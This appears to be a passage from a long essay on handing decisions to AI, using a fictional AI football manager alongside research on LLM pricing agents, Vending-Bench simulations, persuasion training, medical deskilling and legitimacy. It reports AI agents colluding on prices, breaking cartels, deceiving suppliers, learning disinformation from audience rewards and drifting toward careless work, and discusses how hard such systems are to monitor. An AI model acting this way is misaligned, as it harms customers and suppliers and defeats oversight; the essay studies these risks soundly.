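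To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers rewound the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 5 per cent of the difference between cost and the monopoly price, while a sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about as much. Avoiding a price war was therefore part of the reason, though probably a small part, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one.

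The evidence of punishment is also weaker than it was for the older programs. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, an agent whose competitor cut its price by 10 cents cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but so small a cut would hardly deter a competitor from undercutting. The agents may keep prices high mainly because they expect retaliation that would never come, though customers pay the same either way.

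Language models can also limit competition with each other without setting prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several products to supply and divided the market among themselves.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence is from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) had no record of which stations had bought it, so it identified likely adopters by abrupt changes in their pricing habits. Profit margins rose at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those with a local monopoly. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

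This pattern is hard to explain if the software simply calculates better prices, because a monopolist would gain from that too. It is what one would expect if two pricing programs learn to stop undercutting each other. However, the researchers had to infer who used the software and could not see how it worked.

Companies have since begun using generative AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted such tools, as has Xianyu, China's largest online marketplace for second-hand goods.

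### Collusion that nobody intended

Competition law typically forbids agreements between competitors, such as two managers meeting to fix a price. It usually does not forbid two managers from keeping prices up because each has independently noticed that price cuts lead to price wars. Human managers find it fairly hard to keep prices up without talking, but if software can do it easily, this gap in the law becomes much more important.

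Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who does not want to collude and asks the language model whether it would collude. When they asked GPT-4 that question, it answered that it would not. If several merchants rely on such an answer, they may all overcharge their customers in good faith, without having made an agreement or knowing what strategy the software is using.

The obvious legal remedies all have problems. A ban on high prices would require courts to work out what the competitive price should have been. A ban on instructions to collude would achieve nothing here, because the instructions contained none, and a regulator could hardly outlaw a reminder to protect profits. Officials can still demand that firms understand the software they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Their rewinding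 method may help, because an investigator with access to the software could return it to an earlier point and see what happens if a competitor charges less, which is impossible with a human manager.

People also collude without communicating, and more skilled managers may do it more. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while those with lower skills started more price wars and earned less. On that evidence, customers benefit from the price wars that less skilled managers start, and they would lose that benefit if superhuman AI systems set the prices.

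How much rivals can gain from going easy on each other depends on the contest. In the example of two clubs and an ugly tactic, restraint would have benefited both the clubs and the spectators. When rival shops go easy on each other, their customers pay for it. Clubs in a league can gain only a little this way, because one can rise in the table only if another falls. If a quarter of matches are drawn, two equal clubs can expect 2.75 points each from their two meetings in a season. If each lets the other win at home, both get 3. The extra quarter of a point comes at the expense of the other clubs, and spectators watch two fixed matches.

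### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Competition can also stay fierce but reward the wrong conduct. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities to choose between them. Training made the models more likely to write the kind of message that won. In the version shown here, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

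Another language model then checked messages on new subjects for several faults. The table shows each gain next to the faults of the same model after the same training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with each fault, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
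| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%. Populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%. Populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%. Encouraging harm: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%. Encouraging harm: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Nine of the ten fault rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

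The increases are less dramatic than they sound in the paper's summary. The largest figure there, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen. The summary also pairs one model's gain in votes (Llama's) with another model's rise in disinformation (Qwen's). Some of the changes are tiny. In a test with 1,024 products, the number of Qwen's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, and Qwen gained almost no customers.

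El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation increased again, but on average disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of harm fell slightly. So whether these behaviors increase or decrease depends partly on the audience. Still, the evidence seems solid that a model can learn dishonest habits from an audience that never asked for them, because some false statements are more appealing than the truth.

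### A market that selected careless agents

Selection can work without any training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of 20 agents that answered hard arithmetic questions for a fee. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, with a randomly reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

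Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, an agent lost 500 for a wrong answer. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. In a third, there were no payments and the researchers replaced agents at random, which showed the effect of rewording alone. The agents never learned the rules, their results or that they could go bankrupt.

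| Market | Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, a typical early agent lost about 210 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. The agents that survived had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", which stopped them from working through the sums. The charge therefore made the agents less accurate, which no one had intended, because the model needs to write out its steps to get such questions right.

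The result looks like reward hacking, but no agent was pursuing a reward, and inspecting any single agent would have revealed no bad intentions. A firm runs a similar process, knowingly or not, when it tries out many AI agents, drops the expensive ones and copies the rest.

Carelessness did not spread in the other two markets. Accuracy seemed to improve in the market with random replacement, perhaps because reworded instructions tend to be more elaborate, but each market was run only ten times, so this could be chance. In the market with fines, the same process of bankruptcy and copying that had produced careless agents produced agents that were right 94 per cent of the time.

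### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, gives them more freedom. Its simulation puts a model in charge of a vending machine for a year, starting with $500, with the goal of earning as much as possible. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

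Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It finished behind both other models.

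The cartels did not always last. Inc. Russia reports that in another round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the price the next day, and Sol complained to the simulation's management that Opus had broken the agreement. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs and broke 11 agreements in total. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices up more reliably than these, even though they could not talk to each other. That is awkward for competition law, because an investigator would look for evidence such as emails about a minimum price, and agents that cannot talk leave none.

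In September 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. According to its report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of them colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with roughly $8,000 for each of the others.

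A model that behaves well may do so for reasons that would not apply in other situations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 once turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused by saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both refusals kept prices competitive, but a model with Opus 4.8's motive might agree once it was confident nobody was checking.

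### When honesty pays

Competition makes honesty more profitable than lying only if somebody is likely enough to discover the lie and the seller has enough future profit to lose. Many economists would expect competition to punish this sort of conduct, because a seller who lies loses customers to one who doesn't, and a reputation for honesty is worth money. But a lie, like one of G2OAT's fouls, is still worthwhile if the gain exceeds the likely penalty.

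The experiments in which bad conduct spread mostly lacked either a way to detect it or a penalty for it. El and Zou's audience read the sales pitch but never received the product, so it could not discover a lie, though El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. In the market that charged for tokens, agents earned money for wrong answers as well as right ones. In the market with fines, by contrast, detection was certain and the fine was five times the fee, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. Vending-Bench stops after a year, when a good reputation becomes worthless, and its suppliers can't easily check whether a rival's lower quote exists.

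The Arena results don't show whether honesty helps or hurts. Fable 5 proposed cartels and came last. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds, though Altman was praising his own company's product. But GPT-6 Sol won most of its games while keeping goods it hadn't paid for. With four to six games in a round, luck and general ability could easily outweigh any effect of honesty.

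Reputation also doesn't protect customers against silent collusion. They may know that both petrol stations are expensive, but they still need petrol. A third station that charges less helps them, but only as long as its software doesn't learn to match the other two stations' prices.

### From simulations to real markets

El and Zou tested one of their results on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. The figure for the simulated audience was almost the same, at 55.9 per cent. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to people, at least when they were only reading. El and Zou add that the simulated audience may become more realistic as people let AI assistants shop for them, because sellers would then be using their models to persuade other models.

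The vending machine results are harder to apply to real businesses because the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund on the grounds that the customers weren't real. A person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work, and models might similarly distinguish simulations from real business. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, quoted by Inc. Russia, replies that nobody has shown that they do.

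These models are also far from superhuman at the task. GPT-6 Astra has the best average on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-player version, at about $15,500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make roughly $63,000. These tests can't show whether a more capable model would lie less because it had better ways to make money, or lie more successfully.

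Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AIs invent businesses and run them in the real world. The businesses it lists have so far made between zero and four sales each, and all are running at a loss. These systems evidently still lack many of the skills needed to run a company. Setting petrol prices takes far fewer skills, which may be why the effects of delegation appeared there first.

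## What happens to the people who work with the system

A football club managed by an AI still needs people to run training, relay instructions and play. Working under the system can change these people in several ways that commentators tend to lump together as "deskilling". A doctor whose software spots tumours may lose the skill of finding them herself. She may keep the skill but stop looking carefully, because the software nearly always finds them first. She may notice something odd but not act on it, because she no longer thinks of the decision as hers. Or she may object to the software and then resign or lose her job. The difference matters because extra practice would restore a lost skill but wouldn't bring back a doctor who had left.

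### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares this rate at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial, so the software was on some days and off on others.

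The main comparison covers only examinations without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would have concluded that the software raised the rate by about 3 points, although both rates were lower than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such software may exaggerate its benefits for this reason.

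The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't rule out that doctors were hurrying. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

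In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about the study, described it as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

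Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for someone with 28 years' practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which is mostly about attention and responsibility.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

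| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the only clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

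The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest lasting effect. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group's trial lasted about two years, during which they might have improved anyway. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

### Why Go players got better

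Go players fared much better with AI. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and in early 2017 a free program of the same general kind became available. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of individual human moves had been fairly stable until then, but it rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved most. Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment in the Korean army, where Go players had no access to the program. The players in the army did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

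Shin and colleagues (2023) also found that players made more novel moves after these programs appeared, and that novelty was associated with better play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes their finding as a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points out that human players have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often since 2017. Some of the moves that were new to human Go were therefore probably copied from the programs.

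The most likely reason the doctors and the Go players differed is that they used the machine at different times. A Go player chooses a move alone, then checks it against the program's choice after the game. The polyp software marks the screen while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor doesn't have to form an opinion first. On days without AI, the doctor has no way to see what they missed. Go players also have a strong reason to learn, because they have to win without help. This explanation is untested, and Go and colonoscopy differ in many other ways. A fair test would be to show some trainees the software's marks during the examination and others only afterwards, on a recording.

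Like the Go players, Wickersham's players learn from the AI, and G2OAT's video sessions are so clear that the players quickly pick up several styles of play. But Pedro, the assistant coach, and Sebastian Bergkamp, the sporting director, never have to pick a team themselves and compare it with G2OAT's. When the club replaces G2OAT with another AI, nobody suggests that either of them should take over instead.

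Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that losing some skills is acceptable. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the software fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

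That advice assumes there are skilled people to begin with. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that experts learn by doing years of routine work, so a firm that automates this work saves money now but has nobody to replace its experts later. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Their argument is theoretical, and they also think AI could speed up training, as it seems to have done in Go. Still, Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving polyp software to trainees first because they gain most from it, even though they also most need to practise without it.

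### When a more reliable AI makes decisions worse

Staff who keep all their skills still have to decide whether using them is worth the effort. In a 2020 model by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, an organisation gives the final say to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the person can discover useful information if they make an effort. That effort matters less as the AI becomes more reliable, so people may stop making it. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), describing the research, compares this danger to falling asleep at the wheel.

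A simpler example shows how this works. An AI recommends players for a club to sign, and a human scout can study each one before making the final decision. The AI is right with probability $q$. A scout who studies the player catches a mistake with probability $h$ and never overrules a correct recommendation. If the scout earns a bonus $b$ for each correct decision, and studying takes effort worth $k$, it is worth studying only when

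$$b\,h\,(1-q) > k.$$

The table uses a bonus of 10, an effort cost of 1 and an 80 per cent chance of catching a mistake.

| AI's recommendations that are right | Scout's expected gain from studying | Does the scout study? | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.4 | Yes | 94% |
| 85% | 1.2 | Yes | 97% |
| 90% | 0.8 | No | 90% |
| 95% | 0.4 | No | 95% |
| 98% | 0.2 | No | 98% |

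If the club replaces an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time with one that is right 90 per cent of the time, its decisions get worse. They improve only if the new AI is right more than 97 per cent of the time. Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an organisation that needs its people's effort may do better to invest less in the AI's reliability.

An institution may also do better to leave a person in charge. Suppose a club's AI is right 85 per cent of the time, has the final say, and accepts only half of the scout's corrections. Studying is now worth 0.6 to the scout, which is less than the effort it takes, so the scout stops and the club gets 85 per cent of its decisions right instead of 97. But people have aims of their own, and a scout with the final say might, for example, favour players who share an agent with a friend.

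The club could instead pay the scout more. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, any bonus above 12.5 makes studying worthwhile again. But if it is right 98 per cent of the time, the bonus would have to exceed 62.5, and the scout would prevent fewer than two mistakes per hundred decisions. The scout should probably do something else if those mistakes are minor, but may be worth the expense if one of them could bankrupt the club.

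Some experiments suggest that people look less carefully when they have AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used polyp-detection software, and another in which doctors got worse at finding breast cancer when they expected AI support. Tennis officials, by contrast, made fewer mistakes once players could challenge their calls using Hawk-Eye, perhaps because it was used only after the official had decided and could then reveal the error in public.

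### Who gets the blame

A scout who has stopped checking may still get the blame when a signing fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

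One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall. Pilot error contributed to the crash, but automation had also reduced the pilots' chances to practise, and they had to take over the aircraft when its speed readings were unreliable.

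People tend to blame the person nearest to a failure because that person is easy to identify and could, in theory, have intervened. The designers' decisions are harder to trace because many people may have made them years earlier.

In Martinez's story, G2OAT orders the players at Wickersham to take turns fouling, but the referee shows the yellow card to whoever commits the foul. A player who refuses risks his place in the squad. Under G2OAT's successor, the young defender Clive Rouse instinctively takes the ball from an opponent whom the AI has ordered the team to let through. He gives it back at once, but a caricature of his mortified face ends up on T-shirts sold around the world, which mock him for briefly doing his job instead of mocking the system that told him not to.

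People who work with an AI can also feel less responsible for what they do. When opponents foul, Wickersham's supporters sing "We take orders from a robot, what's your excuse?" The song is a joke, like Aaron Miles's remark that his AI lineup wouldn't be his fault, but a player could easily come to believe that following the AI's orders excuses him. Players may then foul with a clear conscience while everyone outside the club holds them responsible.

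Catalini and colleagues expect that in many firms, people will set the aims, machines will do the work, and a small group of people will check the results and accept liability for them. Checking could be a reasonable job if those people have enough time and the power to refuse, but otherwise the firm is paying them mainly to take the blame.

### When the objectors leave

Wickersham gets rid of players who question G2OAT, and a couple of others leave because they don't want to be part of how the team plays. Most players stay, partly because the pay is generous. If five players in a squad of 25 object and all five leave, the remaining squad is unanimous even though nobody has changed their mind. An owner who looked only at the remaining players would conclude that the complaints had stopped.

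The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave, and that those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Many human managers also drive out their critics, but a principal who has bought a superhuman system has an additional reason to ignore objections, because the system is supposed to make decisions that people think are wrong.

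The warnings that finally reach Frederick come from Olivia Madison, the head of communications, and from his son Nico. Neither takes orders from G2OAT, so both can object without losing a place in the team. Giving the system a kinder goal doesn't remove this risk for the players, since G2OAT's successor seeks to get rid of three who refuse to attend its history discussions and visit nursing homes.

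### Telling a brilliant move from an exploit

Supervision is hard even when the staff are skilled, attentive and willing to object. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human making that move at 1 in 10,000. A human supervisor with a veto might well have stopped the move, but it turned out to be exceptionally strong. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses it as an example of something that a machine "knows" and people don't.

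Experts can also recognise that a move is strong but misjudge where it came from. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue outplayed Garry Kasparov in the second game of their 1997 match, Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. The opposite mistake is to trust a system when it is wrong. Anyone who relied on KataGo's confidence just before it lost its ring of stones would have made this mistake.

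Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 orders from an AI manager are exploits that the club would not want, and that a supervisor finds all 20 strange, along with 180 good orders whose purpose isn't obvious. Only one strange order in ten is then an exploit, so a supervisor who vetoes them all blocks nine good orders for each exploit. If the system improves until 480 of its good orders look strange, the supervisor blocks 24 for each exploit. The supervisor is as competent as before, but the strangeness of an order is now much weaker evidence that it is an exploit.

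Frederick's rule that everyone must obey G2OAT without question makes some sense, because a club that cares only about winning would lose more matches if its staff blocked every order they didn't understand. But the rule also leaves them no way to stop an order they understand and know to be wrong.

Match results don't settle the matter the way they eventually do in Go, because a clever formation and a soaked pitch can both win games. But the supervisor doesn't always need to be as skilled as the system. Bergkamp may be unable to tell whether a change of formation is right, but he can see that waving a flag with an opponent's face on it isn't football. Rotating the fouls is harder to spot, because each one looks ordinary and the pattern shows only when somebody counts them.

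A supervisor could ask the system to explain itself, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

In mathematics, people can trust a result without following how the AI reached it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and a Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That check lets people know the proof is correct, even though nobody can take in that much code. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* notes that no equivalent proof can guarantee that an AI agent will obey every restriction on its conduct.

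Without such a check, people have to do the checking, and Catalini and colleagues argue that the time people have for checking will become the main limit on how much useful work AI can do. The cost of having an AI act is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check it, so firms will be tempted to skip the check or have a second AI do it. Using a second AI gives false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. The second AI would also need to be told what to look for. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof has to establish, but no football club has been able to state exactly what sportsmanship requires.

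## When better decisions are not accepted as legitimate

People may refuse to accept a decision even when they can check that it is right. A decision is legitimate when the people it affects accept it because of how it was made, whether or not they like the result.

An accurate decision can lack legitimacy. If a league chairman watched a replay on Sunday, saw that Saturday's winning goal was offside and quietly changed the score, the new score would be more accurate, but nobody would accept it. A decision can also be legitimate without being accurate, as when captains accept a coin toss before a match even though the result has nothing to do with which side deserves to win it.

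Legitimacy also differs from popularity. Supporters hate relegation, but they mostly accept a league table that sends their club down. If the chairman gave the club three extra points to save it from relegation, its supporters might be delighted and still know that the chairman had no right to.

Political philosophers distinguish between whether people accept a decision and whether they ought to. Surveys and votes are evidence only of whether people accept it, and even that is hard to measure because people often go along with decisions they don't accept.

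### When the means are part of the goal

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, and the easiest way would be to carry it there. The rules forbid this and allow only less efficient means, such as hitting the ball with a club from hundreds of yards away. Golfers accept these rules because they make the game possible.

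Chess organisers apply the same idea to computers. A phone can now find better moves than the world champion, but the organisers don't let players consult one during a game, because they care about more than the quality of the moves.

Suits's definition doesn't cover activities whose obstacles have no value. A patient wants the doctor to find the tumour, and would be glad if finding it became easier. Courts are a harder case, because hearing both sides is arguably part of what makes a verdict fair, as well as a way to reach the correct one.

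Opposing supporters sing "You've won the game, but lost your soul" at Wickersham, and Suits's account fits the first half of the chant. Someone who secretly breaks the rules of a game hasn't really won it, but G2OAT doesn't break them in secret. It does lack the attitude Suits describes, because a system that only weighs penalties against the benefits of breaking a rule has no reason to avoid tactics that leave little of a game to play.

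But Suits was writing about players, and no rule of football requires a person to choose the tactics. Tactical thinking could be part of the contest, as it is in chess, or a service to the players, like physiotherapy. In Martinez's story, every club already uses AI to help with recruitment and fitness, and nobody seems to mind.

*After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, helps more with the second half of the chant. MacIntyre calls football, chess and medicine "practices", meaning complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. A practice has internal goods, such as the strategic imagination that chess develops, which people can get only by taking part in that kind of activity. It can also bring external goods, such as money and status, which people can get in other ways.

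MacIntyre imagines a child who doesn't care for chess but gets sweets for playing and more sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, they have no reason not to cheat if they can get away with it. If they come to enjoy chess itself, they have a reason not to cheat, because cheating would spoil what they now want.

G2OAT is like the child who wants only sweets. Promotion brings Wickersham money that another club would otherwise have had, whereas a new way of playing football benefits the whole sport. MacIntyre also warned that practices depend on institutions, such as clubs and hospitals. These institutions have to pursue external goods to survive, and doing so can corrupt the practice. Frederick's club would have faced that danger without an AI, but G2OAT removed the people who might have resisted it.

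Opposing supporters' complaints are weak evidence that anything was wrong, because their teams had just lost. Wickersham's own supporters enjoyed themselves, and sang "You must be human" at teams they were beating. Criticism from Frederick's son, Nico, is stronger evidence, because he objects only to "the way we win". In MacIntyre's terms, the club was collecting external goods, but Nico had come for the goods internal to football.

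One difficulty with this argument is that practices change, and somebody has to decide what counts as excellence in them. Martinez writes that G2OAT's tactical versatility won wide praise at first, so even in the story an AI can add to the internal goods of football. The public also warms to its successor, which is also an AI but plays fairly. People evidently objected more to how G2OAT won than to its being an AI.

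Some people would object to any machine. Cheng, in *When Robots Take the Field*, argues that spectators value athletes' histories, struggles and mistakes, and notes that we would rather watch people run than cheetahs or cars. This is a good reason to keep human players, but it applies less to managers, though they can matter in the same way. Wickersham's sporting director mentions that Leeds still has murals of its former manager Marcelo Bielsa, whom supporters revere more for his philosophy than for getting the club promoted.

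### What the Ballers' supporters thought

Real reactions to an AI manager are scarce. After the Oakland Ballers tried one, *How Can You Not Be Romantic About AI Coaching Your Favorite Baseball*, from the newsletter The Fourth Quarter, collected hostile comments from supporters. One wrote "Literally no one asked for this", and another sarcastically welcomed the chance to make sport "as unfun as possible". The most useful comment came from a supporter who was pleased with the win but never wanted the club to repeat the trial, so a better result would not have changed their mind.

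A few comments chosen by a newsletter can't show what most supporters thought, and the newsletter also gets the score wrong. But supporters had some reason to complain that nobody asked them, since KQED reports that the club had let them buy a share of it through crowdfunding.

Colt Rosensweig, the supporter who managed a game for the Ballers in 2026, had no better claim to competence than the software. AP reports that the club chose her using a playful statistic that credits supporters for how well the team does when they attend. According to Rosensweig, the club's co-founder said she was 2.4 times luckier than any other fan. There is no survey of how the crowd felt about that either, but the club treated the job as an honour for a loyal supporter and did not consider skill.

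### Can a correct decision be inadmissible?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that an AI's decision can be unacceptable even if it is correct and the AI has foreseen how everyone will respond. Their argument has three premises:

- Arrangements that coordinate people, such as markets and courts, work only while the people in them accept them. Otherwise people resist, find ways around the arrangement or leave.
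- Acceptance depends on recognised procedures through which those affected can contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons.
- An AI that imposes whatever it calculates to be best bypasses those procedures.

They conclude that the lack of due process "delegitimizes the result", and they treat due process as a requirement that no gain in efficiency can outweigh. They add that every objective favours some values over others, so choosing one settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. When Frederick told G2OAT to win, he settled a disagreement among people in Wickersham about what the club was for.

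The argument uses "legitimacy" for both the factual question of whether people stop cooperating with a system and the moral question of whether its decisions are inadmissible. Football's disputes over video refereeing provide some evidence on the first.

### Video referees in Sweden, Norway and England

A video assistant referee (VAR) is a person, not an AI, who watches replays and advises the referee on the pitch. VAR is a good test of whether people accept a procedure because it corrects mistakes.

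Members must hold a majority of the votes in each Swedish club, so supporters can tell their club what to do. Ola Thews, a leader of AIK's largest supporters' group, helped pass a motion against VAR at the Stockholm club. AP's report in the Malta Independent (2024) quotes him calling VAR "a symbol of modern, commercialized-to-the-point-of-destruction football". Other clubs passed similar motions. *Swedish clubs reject introduction of VAR into top-tier league* (Inside World Football, 2024) reports that Fredrik Reinfeldt, the president of the Swedish football association, had favoured VAR but dropped it in 2024 after counting 18 elite clubs and two districts against it.

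Swedish opponents of VAR had several reasons. The Meath Chronicle's *Sweden sees itself as ‘leader’ over its rejection of VAR* quotes Malmö's chief executive as saying that without it "you let the feelings go" when a goal goes in. Players objected as well as supporters, and Heavy's *Sweden Said No to VAR* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of player representatives at a 2024 meeting were against it. The league still has no VAR, and its biggest clubs draw large crowds, though they might with VAR too.

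Norway introduced video assistant referees (VAR) in 2023. Protesters threw objects onto pitches and halted matches in 2024, and in January 2025, 19 of the 32 clubs in the top two divisions voted to scrap the system. But the final decision belonged to the whole football federation, including its many amateur clubs, which voted 321 to 129 to keep VAR at its annual meeting in March 2025. In November 2026, 19 top clubs signed a new proposal to abolish it, as Flashscore's *19 Norwegian clubs submit VAR bid* reports. The federation will vote again in March, according to B.T.'s *Norske klubber gør klar til ny kamp om VAR* (2026).

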